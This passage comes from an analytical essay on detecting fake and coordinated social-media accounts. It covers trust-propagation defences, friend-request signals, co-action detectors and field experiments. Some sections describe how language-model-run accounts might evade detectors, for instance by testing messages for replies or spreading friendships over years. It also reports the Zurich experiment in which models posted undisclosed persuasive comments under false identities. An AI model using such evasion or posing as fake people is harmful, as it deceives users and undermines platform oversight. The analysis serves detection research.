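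All three proofs also assume that the genuine region is "fast mixing", meaning a random walk of about log n steps can end up almost anywhere in it. SybilRank also needs trustworthy starting accounts, because a fake among them would receive trust that never had to cross an attack edge. On Tuenti, a Spanish network with 11 million users, Cao and colleagues had staff inspect about 100 randomly chosen accounts from different communities and used only those that passed. Spreading the trust over many accounts also reduces the damage from one mistake.

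The bounds are much less useful against a small campaign than against a mass attack. LKM Company's network used roughly 250 accounts for comments on X. If the bound allows ten fakes per attack edge, a campaign of that size needs only 25 attack edges for all its accounts to fit within the bound. In a test by Viswanath and colleagues with an average of 789 attack edges and up to 1,000 added fakes, SybilGuard and SybilLimit marked few of the accounts as fake because there weren't enough fakes to exceed the bound. A ranking may still put a small campaign near the bottom, but none of these theorems guarantees it.

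### Where the assumptions fail

Findings differ on how well connected genuine users are. Yu and colleagues tested samples of up to nearly a million accounts from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps. Cao and colleagues cite later measurements in which some social networks mixed more slowly than expected.

Viswanath and colleagues compared four defences, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that all of them in effect pick out the community around the trusted account. Genuine users in other communities can therefore look like fakes. In one experiment, they gradually rearranged the ties in a network of 512 genuine accounts until only five connected its two halves, and attached 256 fakes by 40 random ties. As the number of ties between the halves fell, the AUC of every defence dropped to nearly 0.5. At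 the end, the trusted account's half had about 20 ties to fakes and five to the other genuine half. Across eight real networks, the correlation between community strength and AUC was −0.81.

An operator can do more damage by choosing where the attack edges go. On a Facebook network of graduate students at Rice University, Viswanath and colleagues kept the number of attack edges the same but moved them closer and closer to the trusted account. The AUC dropped well below 0.5, so the defences ranked fakes above genuine users.

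Choosing trusted accounts in every community, as Cao and colleagues do, solves much of the first problem. Choosing them at random makes the second attack harder because the operator has to guess which accounts are trusted. Neither measure helps if the operator can get attack edges almost everywhere. Cao and colleagues simulated 5,000 fakes attached to a 10,000-account sample of Facebook, and SybilRank's AUC had fallen to 0.7 by the time the fakes had 1,500 attack edges.

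Alvisi, Clement and colleagues asked in *SoK* how many attack edges fake accounts need to hide completely. They imagined an operator who copies an entire genuine network and then requests as many attack edges as the original has ties. The copy has the same distribution of popular and unpopular accounts even with no attack edges. Conductance is the hardest property to preserve. A group's conductance is the number of ties that leave the group divided by the sum of its members' tie counts. A network's conductance is the lowest value for any group with no more than half of the network's total tie count, so a large block of fakes behind a few attack edges lowers it.

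They tried this on 63,392 Facebook accounts from New Orleans with 816,886 ties, where the estimated conductance was 0.020. When genuine users accepted 1% of the requests, conductance fell to 0.005, which would reveal the attack. When they accepted 10%, it was 0.020 again, so the block of fakes stopped standing out somewhere between those two rates. At 10%, the operator had 81,434 attack edges, or about 1.3 for each genuine user. The conductance values are approximations because computing them exactly is impractical for networks this large.

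Real operators' behaviour hasn't always matched the theory. Alvisi and colleagues report that the best defences failed against crude attacks modelled on the Chinese network Renren, where fakes mostly didn't form tight groups. They recommend helping each genuine user list nearby accounts that are safe to trust, instead of trying to classify everyone.

### What changes when a language model writes the messages

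The number of attack edges depends on whom the operator approaches and who accepts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, treat the two separately. They call a user resistant if the user rejects requests from fakes. They simulate three kinds of operator: some approach people at random, some prefer people who are well connected or have accepted fakes before, and some start with the friends of a user whose position in the network a fake has copied, then work outwards.

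They also use resistance to identify genuine accounts. If a genuine user is known to be resistant, anyone that user has connected with must be genuine too, and if one of those contacts is also resistant, the same is true of that contact's connections. A platform could find out who is resistant by sending requests from dummy accounts, but the results would depend on how convincing the dummies were. Someone who turns down a stranger with an empty profile may well accept one who has spent three weeks discussing the same football club. If the platform wrongly labels even one user as resistant, it could then accept a string of fakes as genuine.

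Before language models, a person had to read each answer in a long exchange with a genuine user and think of a suitable reply, and an operator with 5,000 fakes couldn't pay for that much work. Cao and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that cheap fakes can't befriend many real users. A model can keep up thousands of such exchanges at once, so even a cheap fake can now be pleasant to talk to.

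Frequent, reciprocal interaction among the fakes now also costs the operator almost nothing. This badly weakens a score calculated from one pair of accounts at a time, but it doesn't help the fakes under trust propagation, where the operator gains only from more or heavier attack edges, as the small network showed.

Language models haven't reduced the effort a genuine user, C, must put into a conversation with a fake account, F. C still has to read F's messages and repeatedly decide to answer them, using time that could go to friends. The operator can't make that decision for C, but a model can make C more likely to answer, and the method is quite sensitive to that.

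If C answers F ten times, the attack edge weighs 1, and the weighted network becomes identical to the unweighted one. The lowest genuine score is then only three times the fakes' score. Suppose B also answers G ten times, and A answers H ten times. After three steps H, which has befriended the trusted account A, scores 6.2, while B and C score 5.3 and F and G score 2.7. A scores only 1.8 because it gave away all its trust at the first step. Three sustained friendships are enough to give a fake the highest score here, but this network has only three genuine users, and each has befriended a fake. On a large platform the operator would need attack edges on roughly the scale of the New Orleans simulation, and we can't tell from theory whether models raise acceptance rates to that level.

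Refusals can also help identify fake accounts. In *SybilFence*, Cao and Yang (2013) accept that fakes can evade older defences by soliciting many connections to real users, and propose adding users' negative feedback as a signal. An operator who sends ten times as many messages will get more replies but also more rejections and blocks, unless the messages have become better as well as easier to produce.

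### Whether a shared aim still shows

The human-like agents that Schroeder and colleagues expect to evade synchrony detectors would also have abilities that help them win attack edges. They can map a network, find its communities and approach each one using its slang and appealing to its beliefs. They can try many versions of a message, see which get a response, and spread the best across the group within moments. They can also stay in a community for a very long time, since they need no sleep or wages.

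If all this works, the operator no longer needs the fakes to boost each other, and the weak ties to genuine users that the theory predicts would gradually strengthen. But Schroeder and colleagues describe what agents could do, not how often a detector misses them, and they distinguish documented trends from projections. Their strongest point against trust propagation is that an operator can test messages and so optimise directly for returned replies, the one quantity in the small network that the operator couldn't simply create.

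They still recommend that platforms watch continuously for statistically unusual coordination, which they call an imperfect fingerprint. They expect attackers to respond by training agents to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements.

Co-author Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, thinks detection remains possible. In an article republished by Stuff, he writes that even when agents look different from each other, their underlying objectives often produce patterns in timing, movement through the network and narrative development that are unlikely to arise naturally. He also describes a simulation in which infiltrating the target community was by far the most effective tactic, so operators have good reason to seek attack edges.

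Menczer's argument offers a different signal, closer to co-action ties, which could work even if fakes do form strong ties to genuine users. It doesn't show that they lack such ties. Suppose fifty agents are deployed to influence the same local election. Each may write in its own style and build friendships that score well, but all fifty would be making friends in the same town during the same few months. He gives no error rates in the article, and a few hundred real volunteers joining a candidate's campaign will also appear in the same place at about the same time.

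An operator could make the pattern harder to see by spreading the friendships over several years. Waiting takes little effort when a model runs the account, and older friendships would also get better tie strength scores. But the operator would have to know years in advance which town's voters would matter.

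## Tests on past fake and coordinated accounts

Researchers have tested both readings of tie strength on accounts that a platform had banned or that the researchers had bought themselves. Genuine users responded differently to most of these fakes, but the fakes clustered together much less than the theory assumed. Detectors that look for shared behaviour caught almost all the accounts in some campaigns but did worse than guessing on another.

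### Friend requests on Renren

Renren, a Chinese social network much like Facebook, had 120 million users when it gave outside researchers full access to its logs. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, began with 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine Renren accounts that volunteers had checked by hand.

People accepted 79% of friend requests from genuine users, but only 26% of those from fakes. The researchers also counted the friendships among each account's first 50 friends. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, an average of about 47 were friends if the account was genuine, and fewer than one if it was fake. These measures are the friendship versions of reciprocity and contact overlap, and both separated the groups in the direction the theory predicts.

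A simple rule combined the two measures with how often an account sent requests. It detected 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine accounts. A machine learning classifier did about as well. But half the test accounts were fake. If only 1% of a network's accounts were fake, about a third of those flagged would be genuine.

Renren put a version of this detector into service in August 2010 and had banned about 100,000 accounts with it by the following February. It had also caught about 560,000 fakes by other means since 2008. Yang and colleagues used both sets to check whether fakes form the tight groups that trust propagation relies on. Most did not, and over 70% had no ties to other fakes. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 ties to each other and 9.8 million attack edges (ties to genuine accounts), or about 155 per fake. Every connected group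 had more attack edges than internal ties.

Even the ties between fake accounts seem to have been accidental. Operators used software that searched for popular users and sent them friend requests. Successful fakes were popular too, so the software sometimes picked one, and fakes accepted nearly every request they got. The ties between fakes also appeared at random points in the accounts' lives, whereas operators who linked their accounts deliberately would probably have done so before approaching strangers.

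This evidence is biased because Renren's new detector flagged accounts whose friends did not know each other and would have missed fakes that had befriended one another in tight groups. But Renren had caught about 85% of the accounts by other methods, so the bias probably can't explain the whole result.

Renren's fake accounts had many genuine users as friends, although most people rejected their requests. The accounts often used photos of attractive young people, and an operator who sends enough requests can gain many friends even if only 26% are accepted. An outsider with only the list of friendships would have seen 155 friends and none of the rejections.

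### Whom a new Facebook account approaches

By 2020, rejected friend requests alone were a much weaker signal. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) found in *Friend or Faux* that the share of requests rejected gave an AUC generally below 0.7 for new Facebook accounts. Facebook was disabling most fakes within minutes of registration, so those that lasted long enough to send requests may have been the more convincing ones.

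The detector SybilEdge also uses information about who accepted or rejected each friend request. Some people accept almost anyone, so their acceptance is not useful evidence, while others are far more likely to accept a genuine account than a fake one. Whom an account sends requests to also helps distinguish genuine accounts from fakes, since 65% of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to get a given request from one kind of account as from the other.

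SybilEdge combines these clues with Bayes' rule. Its formula is equivalent to

odds of being fake = π/(1 − π) × Π (r_F / r_G) × (q_F / q_G)

Here π is the share of new accounts that are fake, and the product runs over everyone the account has approached. For each of these people, r_F and r_G are the chances that a fake and a genuine account, respectively, would choose to approach them. Similarly, q_F and q_G are the chances that the person would answer as they did if the sender were fake or genuine.

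Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a new account sends requests to three people. Fake accounts are 1.5 times as likely as genuine ones to pick each of these people. Each person accepts 80% of genuine requests and 40% of fake ones. The chance that the account is fake rises from 5% to 83% if all three refuse, and falls to about 2% if all three accept.

SybilEdge moves each person's acceptance rates for fakes and for genuine accounts closer to their overall rate, and the adjustment is larger for people who have answered fewer requests. Someone who has turned down two fakes therefore counts for much less than someone who has turned down two hundred.

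Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests and used it to classify accounts that joined the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, the AUC was 0.91. A version that used only people's answers to the requests, and ignored whom the account had sent them to, had an AUC of 0.80.

They also compared SybilEdge with older friendship methods, including SybilRank, among roughly a million users in one country. None of the older methods scored above 0.77. The best of them did no better than guessing on accounts that had sent more than 45 friend requests, because the busiest fakes had befriended many people who accept anyone. SybilRank tended to rank these fakes as more genuine than real new users with few friends.

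A language model that only writes messages wouldn't change whom the account approaches, but one that also picks the targets could learn to approach the same people that genuine newcomers do. Facebook could then give less weight to the choice of targets, which would protect against this but push the AUC back towards 0.80.

### Bought accounts on VKontakte

Kolomeets, Chechulin and Kotenko (2021), in *Bot detection by friends graph in social networks*, used only data that an outsider can collect from VKontakte, a Russian network similar to Facebook. To find accounts known to be for hire, they created groups too absurd for real users to join and bought likes for them from three sellers. This gave them 2,461 accounts, which they compared with 3,031 users from ten ordinary groups, such as one for a hockey club and one for software developers.

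One study mapped the network of each account's friends, leaving out the account itself, and described that network with 78 numbers. A neural network trained on these numbers had an AUC of 0.94, but wrongly flagged 7% of genuine users. Some of the numbers are account IDs rather than measures of ties. These IDs may reveal roughly when people registered, so part of the success could come from the accounts' ages.

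Results were less consistent for kinds of account missing from the training data. When Kolomeets and colleagues left the most expensive-looking accounts out of training, the neural network's AUC on them was 0.84. A random forest, another standard classifier, had an AUC of 0.66 and caught only 37% of them. One seller's accounts were hard to recognise after training on the other two sellers' accounts, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.72. Surprisingly, both classifiers still scored above 0.9 on accounts that real people probably rented out on an exchange when that exchange was left out of training.

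*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) presents a method that labels all the accounts in a network at once. It solves a minimum cut problem, finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates bots from people. The method was more accurate than competing methods on networks of tens of thousands of users discussing geopolitics. But it was designed to detect automated accounts, and accounts run by people at a troll farm might not behave like automated ones.

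### Linking accounts by what they share

Most tests on political campaigns use co-action ties instead. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method and applies it to cases such as the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and attempts to manipulate cryptocurrency prices. Later studies mostly follow the same steps.

The analyst first lists which accounts used which items, such as hashtags, links or reposted posts. Rare items get more weight, often by multiplying each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used gets a weight of 1.1, and one that only 10 used gets 4.6. The analyst then compares each pair of accounts by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they had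 no items in common. This connects a very large number of accounts, so the analyst finally removes the weaker connections.

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested these choices on 49 million tweets from campaigns that Twitter had attributed to six countries or groups of countries, and from ordinary users who discussed the same topics. They built five networks, one each for shared reposts, shared URLs, shared hashtag sequences, similar wording and very fast reposting. Keeping only the strongest connections between accounts, with the strict cut-offs of earlier research, gave average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61. When they chose the cut-offs that worked best on the labelled accounts, the averages rose only to between 0.52 and 0.72.

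Pruning accounts instead of links worked better. The researchers merged the five networks and kept the accounts with high eigenvector centrality, meaning those linked to many other well-linked accounts. The average AUC rose to 0.83, and including the strength of the links did not improve it. Campaign accounts stood out more for resembling many others slightly than for resembling one other account very closely, which is a problem for any detector that looks for pairs with suspiciously strong links.

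Merging helped because campaigns coordinate in different ways. Shared reposts linked 94% of the Cuban campaign's accounts but only 58% of the Chinese campaign's. Links to the same web pages connected 44% of the Cuban accounts and 77% of the Chinese ones.

Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on the merged network, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.94. Trained classifiers can perform worse on campaigns that weren't in their training data. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that coordination patterns reliably separated known campaigns from ordinary activity, but performance fell on new campaigns and on legitimate communities.

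Pruning links can remove most accounts from a comparison. For *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) collected 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from October to December 2023, and included 49,333 of those accounts in the final comparison. They kept only the top 0.001% of links and ignored groups of fewer than six accounts, which left 541 accounts in 11 groups. All the remaining links came from reposting the same people or using the same words, and none came from hashtags, web pages or images. No two accounts were linked in more than one way.

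Some of the 11 groups look like propaganda and others like activism. The largest group amplified accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, while another copied a ceasefire appeal from a Quaker lobbying organisation. The accounts the groups promoted generally got little engagement from anyone else, which fits the idea that campaigns have weak ties to genuine users. But nobody had labelled these accounts as fake or genuine, so the study's error rate is unknown.

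### Similarity beyond chance

Two very active accounts will share many of the same popular items even if they are unrelated. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, corrected for this with a null model that covers reposted posts, hashtags and links.

Their null model in effect shuffles the items among the accounts, so that each account stays as active and each item as popular as before. For each combination of activity levels, they drew 100,000 random similarities and counted how many were at least as high as the one they had observed. If β of the draws are that high, the pair's p-value is

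p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

A low p-value means that chance rarely produces so much similarity. Correcting for chance matters because accounts that use more hashtags look more alike by chance. The typical chance similarity is about 0.2 when both accounts have used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 when both have used 500. In the Cuban data, two pairs had a similarity of about 0.74, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the busier pair had one above 0.9, so the busier pair was less alike than chance would predict.

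Each pair can have up to three p-values, one for each kind of item. Silva and colleagues either kept the smallest or multiplied them together. They then turned the pairs' values into a score for each account in four ways, which makes eight variants. Averaging their results for the individual campaigns gives these mean AUCs:

| How an account gets its score | Smallest p-value per pair | Product of p-values per pair |
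| --- | --- | --- |
| Its most suspicious partner | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| All partners' values multiplied | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Number of partners with values below 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Eigenvector centrality among such partners | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Scoring an account by its single most suspicious partner worked worst when only the smallest p-value was kept for each pair of accounts. Evidence from many partners helped, much as Luceri and colleagues had found. The best variant multiplies all the p-values together, but its lead over counting suspicious partners is tiny compared with the differences between campaigns.

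The next table gives that variant's AUC for each of the nine campaigns, which Twitter attributed to state actors. "Scored" accounts are those active enough for the method to use. The last column comes from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which compiled the data.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts | Scored | AUC | Replies as a share of the campaign's posts |
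| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 | 0.93 | 7% |
| UAE | 3,658 | 2,822 | 0.88 | 7% |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 | 0.76 | 11% |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 0.67 | 9% |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 0.34 | 16% |

For Iran 6, the method ranked genuine accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.66, but an analyst facing a new campaign could not know to reverse it.

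The AUCs also cover only accounts active enough to score, meaning those with at least ten relevant posts and ten different items that other accounts had also used. Half of the campaign accounts met these requirements, but under 4% of the genuine ones did. In Iran 4, 91% of the campaign's accounts got no score. The filter also left almost equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, a far higher share of fakes than on a real platform.

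### Do the two kinds of tie catch the same accounts?

Breuer and colleagues got an AUC of 0.91 on Facebook, scoring new accounts of all kinds from private records of friend requests. Silva and colleagues got 0.75 with the null model, scoring political campaigns from public posts. Because the accounts and data differed, the higher AUC doesn't show that friendship ties work better. A fair comparison would run both kinds of score on the same accounts.

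The data that Seckin and colleagues compiled could support part of such a test, because it records whom each account replied to, mentioned and reposted. But reciprocity would be hard to measure. A genuine user's reply to a campaign account appears only if that user is in the comparison group and wrote the reply on a day for which the researchers collected that user's posts.

The reply shares in the table hint at what the test might find. The null model did best on campaigns that rarely replied and worst on those that replied often. The Venezuelan accounts wrote 984,980 posts, of which five were replies. A tie strength score based on replies would have had almost nothing to count there, while shared behaviour separated the accounts perfectly. In Iran 1, where the null model struggled, nearly a third of the posts were replies, so a tie strength score would have had plenty to count. The table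 covers only nine campaigns, four of them Iranian, so the pattern may come from something else these operations had in common. The pattern also doesn't show whether a tie strength score would have worked on Iran 1.

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for looking at whom accounts talk to. The researchers compared 20 detectors of shared behaviour on all 26 campaigns in the same collection. The detector that counted how many reposts two accounts had in common came last, and it failed on the Iranian campaigns. One of the best detectors linked accounts that mentioned the same people at about the same time. It ranked second on a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts, and first by average rank across six measures.

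Their own method did best on large, pure groups. It keeps four kinds of shared action separate and gives more weight to actions close together in time. Each shared action adds e^(−βΔt)/(n − 1) to a pair's link, where Δt is the time between the two accounts' actions, n is the number of accounts that took the same action, and β sets how quickly the weight falls as Δt grows. A shared hashtag can add at most 0.1 if 11 accounts used it, and at most 0.001 if 1,001 did.

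Mentioning the same people is a co-action tie, but it provides the same sort of clue that SybilEdge uses. SybilEdge also did much better once it considered whom an account approached. Iannucci and colleagues argue that friendships and follows may not be enough to expose groups that are trying to hide, but they did not test those ties.

Language models could make campaigns look more like the Iranian ones. Replies now take little effort to produce, so operators have less reason to run accounts that only broadcast links and hashtags, which were the easiest to detect from shared behaviour.

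### What takedown lists leave out

A takedown list contains only the accounts that a platform found. Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter's method for identifying campaign accounts is opaque. If Twitter looked for accounts that shared the same links, a detector that does the same will score well partly because it repeats Twitter's search. Campaigns that evaded Twitter are missing from the list, and some of their accounts may be in the comparison group, where correctly flagging them would count as a false positive.

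Facebook's labels have a similar problem, since they came from its own classifiers. Breuer and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels at random, and SybilEdge still had an AUC above 0.80 for accounts with more than 20 requests. But a platform's mistakes aren't random, because it is most likely to miss the fakes that behave most like genuine users, which are also the fakes with strong ties to genuine users.

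Buying accounts, as the VKontakte researchers did, avoids this dependence on the platform. But researchers can only buy accounts that are openly for sale, and a government's own campaign accounts probably aren't.

The genuine accounts in these tests are also a rough sample. Seckin and colleagues found them by searching for users of a campaign's hashtags on the same days the campaign used them. They warn that a popular hashtag such as #crypto will bring in spammers, who are coordinated and inauthentic but count as genuine in the data. They have each campaign account's whole history, sometimes over many years, but at most 100 posts from a genuine user on each matching day, and a detector might partly be picking up that difference. The choice of comparison group can even determine whether there seems to be any coordination. Silva and colleagues make this point in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*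 (2025), which assesses claims that different states' campaigns had coordinated with each other.

The labelled data is also old. Data on the 26 campaigns ends in 2020 or earlier, at least two years before ChatGPT came out, and the Renren, Facebook and VKontakte accounts are from 2021 or earlier. These tests can show which kinds of tie exposed fake accounts run by people and simple software, but they include no accounts run by today's language models. Newer labelled data is scarce because Twitter ended researchers' cheap access to posts and platforms now release little about the operations they find.

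More recent data is available, but it lacks reliable labels. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared behaviour in 793,000 videos about the 2024 US election. It found clusters of accounts that posted near-identical videos with AI-generated voices, and some had almost the same usernames or kept swapping them. TikTok had suspended or removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts, so a test that treated the rest as genuine would have counted most of these detections as false alarms.

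## Field experiments on how readily genuine users respond to fake accounts

Researchers who run fake accounts know which accounts are fake, whom each one approached and who responded, so they don't depend on a platform's labels. Several have done this on live platforms to test whether genuine users withhold ties from fakes, as trust propagation assumes. Most counted quick responses, such as an accepted friend request or a returned like. A high tie strength score normally takes many exchanges between the same two people, and the experiments provide much less evidence about those.

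The three oldest experiments predate ChatGPT. Their fake accounts posted random quotations, copied tweets or pet photos, so the results show how people treated accounts that couldn't hold a conversation.

### Friend requests on Facebook

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), ran 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 users picked at random, and 976 of them (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for fake accounts with women's profiles and 15.9% for those with men's.

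The fake accounts then sent friend requests to friends of the people who had accepted, so each new target had at least one friend in common with the fake account. The paper gives 1,921 acceptances from 3,517 requests, or 54.6%. The Register (2011) reported 2,079, or 59%, which fits better with the paper's total of 3,055 acceptances. On either count, the rate was about three times as high as among strangers. The acceptance rate also depended on the number of mutual friends, with a maximum of 80%.

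Mutual friends may not explain the whole increase. The second group consisted of friends of people who accept strangers, and they may have been just as willing to accept them. They probably also had more friends than the average user, since someone with 500 friends appears on far more friend lists than someone with 20. In the first round, users with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger. Still, Boshmaf and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nagle and Singh that also found a threefold effect, so mutual friends probably matter a good deal.

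This makes contact overlap less reliable for spotting fakes. The fakes had an average of 30 genuine friends, while the average Facebook user had about 130. If a fake with 30 friends shared 11 of them with a user who had 130, their overlap would be 11/147, or 0.07. That is more than half the 0.125 of the two real friends in the earlier worked example, and the fake would have reached it through accepted requests alone. The Adamic–Adar measure would help a little, because people who accept strangers tend to have many friends and so count for less as shared contacts.

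The experiment also gave each fake about 30 attack edges, far more than the bounds for trust propagation allow. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that it isn't safe to assume fakes lack ties to genuine users. They also made the stronger claim that fakes can have "arbitrarily many" such ties, which is hard to reconcile with 30 friends in eight weeks.

Mutual friends also make the dummy requests proposed by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan less reliable, because a user who rejects a dummy account with no mutual friends may accept a fake account with ten.

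Boshmaf and colleagues did not measure whether any of the 3,055 new friends wrote to a fake account or answered its posts. The closest evidence of initiative by genuine users was 331 friend requests that the fake accounts received from friends of their friends.

### Returned follows, likes and replies

*Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) reports how users responded to 120 fake accounts that posted, reposted and followed people for 30 days. The accounts gained 4,999 follows from 1,952 users. In addition, 1,187 users replied to them, mentioned them, or reposted or favourited their tweets, for a total of 2,128 interactions.

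That is an average of 1.8 interactions per responding user, possibly spread over several fakes. Ties this weak would score very low. However, the fakes could not write replies, so anyone who tried to start a conversation got no answer. The experiment therefore can't show how long people would have kept talking to an account that replied, as one run by a language model can.

Half the fake accounts only copied other people's tweets. The rest also posted text from a Markov generator, a simple program that strings words together according to how often they follow each other in sample tweets. One result was "Why isn't go in the morning! night y'all". Surprisingly, the accounts that posted such text got much more interaction than those that only copied. But the comparison leaves out suspended accounts, and Twitter suspended more of the accounts with generated text, so those that remained may have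 been the more convincing ones. Even so, bad prose clearly didn't do much to stop accounts from getting likes or replies, and a language model's better prose may matter less for getting a first response than for getting later ones.

Responses also depended on whom the fake accounts targeted. Software developers picked without regard to whom they knew responded the most, while a tightly connected group of developers responded the least. Freitas and colleagues infer that close-knit groups are far harder to infiltrate, which would support using tie strength scores. But the connected developers also had more followers and influence than the others, and popular people may ignore more strangers.

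In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) measured reciprocity more directly. They studied commercial services that log in to a customer's Instagram account and follow or like strangers in the hope that some will reciprocate. The researchers created accounts with photos of dogs, cats, lizards or food and enrolled them in three of these services. Most accounts had little beyond the photos, but some also had a name, a biography and a profile picture.

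| The service's action | The other user's response | Bare accounts | Fuller profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | Follow | 10.3–13.0% | 12.0–16.1% |
| Follow | Like | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Like | Like | 1.5–2.1% | 3.5–3.9% |
| Like | Follow | 0.1–1.4% | 0.2–1.8% |

Fifty similar accounts that did nothing received no likes or follows, so the services' approaches must have prompted the responses. The figures for fuller profiles are shaky because they come from one account for each combination of service and type of action.

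The services also seem to have chosen people who were likely to respond. The median user they approached followed 555 to 684 accounts, compared with 465 for Instagram users in general, and had 384 to 498 followers, compared with 796. A random user would probably return fewer follows than the table suggests.

These rates are low, but they are high enough for a fake account to gain many ties that score well on the simple reciprocity ratio, which ignores the volume of interaction. An account that followed 1,000 strangers would end up with 100 to 160 perfectly reciprocal ties and no conversations. A score that also counts interaction volume would rate such ties much lower.

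A platform could look at the 84% to 90% of follows that nobody returned, but unreturned follows don't prove that an account is fake. DeKoven and colleagues identified more than 130,000 Instagram accounts that used these services within 90 days, and many customers also used their accounts for ordinary activity.

The Instagram rates are also a useful check on simulations. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan suggest a probability of one half that a user who has accepted a link from a fake account will link back. The rate measured on Instagram is far lower, but it covers everyone the services followed, including people who wouldn't have accepted a request.

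### Replies to comments written by language models

The best-known experiment with model-written accounts took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had language models write comments on the forum without telling anyone there.

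The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) covers comments that language models wrote on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared, which left 478. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A researcher checked every comment before it was posted.

| What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| The post alone | 16.8% |
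| The post and the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% |
| The post, with training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 2.7% |

A poster has to reply to award a delta, so the reply rates were at least this high. The abstract doesn't report replies without a delta. The forum was also about as favourable a setting as the researchers could have found, because everyone who posts there is asking for an answer. A model that approached strangers on X would probably get fewer replies.

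The missing posts are a more serious problem because they made up over half the total. If they were spread evenly over the three groups and none had led to a delta, the rates would drop to between 4% and 8%. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the experiment for not controlling for deleted posts, trolls and other bots. Other bots matter particularly for tie strength, because a reply from one would look like a tie to a genuine user.

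Knowing more about the poster hardly helped, and the model trained on the community's own successful comments did worst. This is weak evidence against Schroeder and colleagues' prediction that agents will win over communities by adopting their slang. The other two groups used a mixture of different models, so the difference may have had little to do with style.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of the three methods and did not set out to build relationships with particular users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments, well above the number of posts, so some may have been follow-ups in the same discussion. The abstract has no figures on how long exchanges lasted or whether anyone sought out the same account again, but it does report that the accounts collected over 10,000 points of karma,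 Reddit's measure of reputation. Karma comes from votes, and Reddit doesn't show who cast them, so an outsider can't use them to measure ties.

Measuring the ties now would be difficult. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts and their comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a released collection of the comments, but it focuses on the identities the models claimed and how they tried to persuade people.

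### Objections to the Zurich experiment

The researchers had not asked the users or moderators for consent, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which can hardly function if members suspect each other of being bots.

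According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. Pursuit adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that nobody consulted it about the later switch to messages based on guesses about each user.

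The researchers replied that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it, since real manipulators don't disclose what they are doing. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but initially argued that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. It later promised stricter reviews.

Earlier experiments had deceived people too. In the Facebook experiment, researchers used fake accounts to collect private details such as email addresses and birth dates, with the approval of a university ethics board, and deleted the data afterwards. A study of lasting ties would have to go further than any of these, because genuine users would need to spend weeks or months befriending someone who doesn't exist. I think that is harder to justify ethically than a single misleading comment.

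### Accounts the platforms caught

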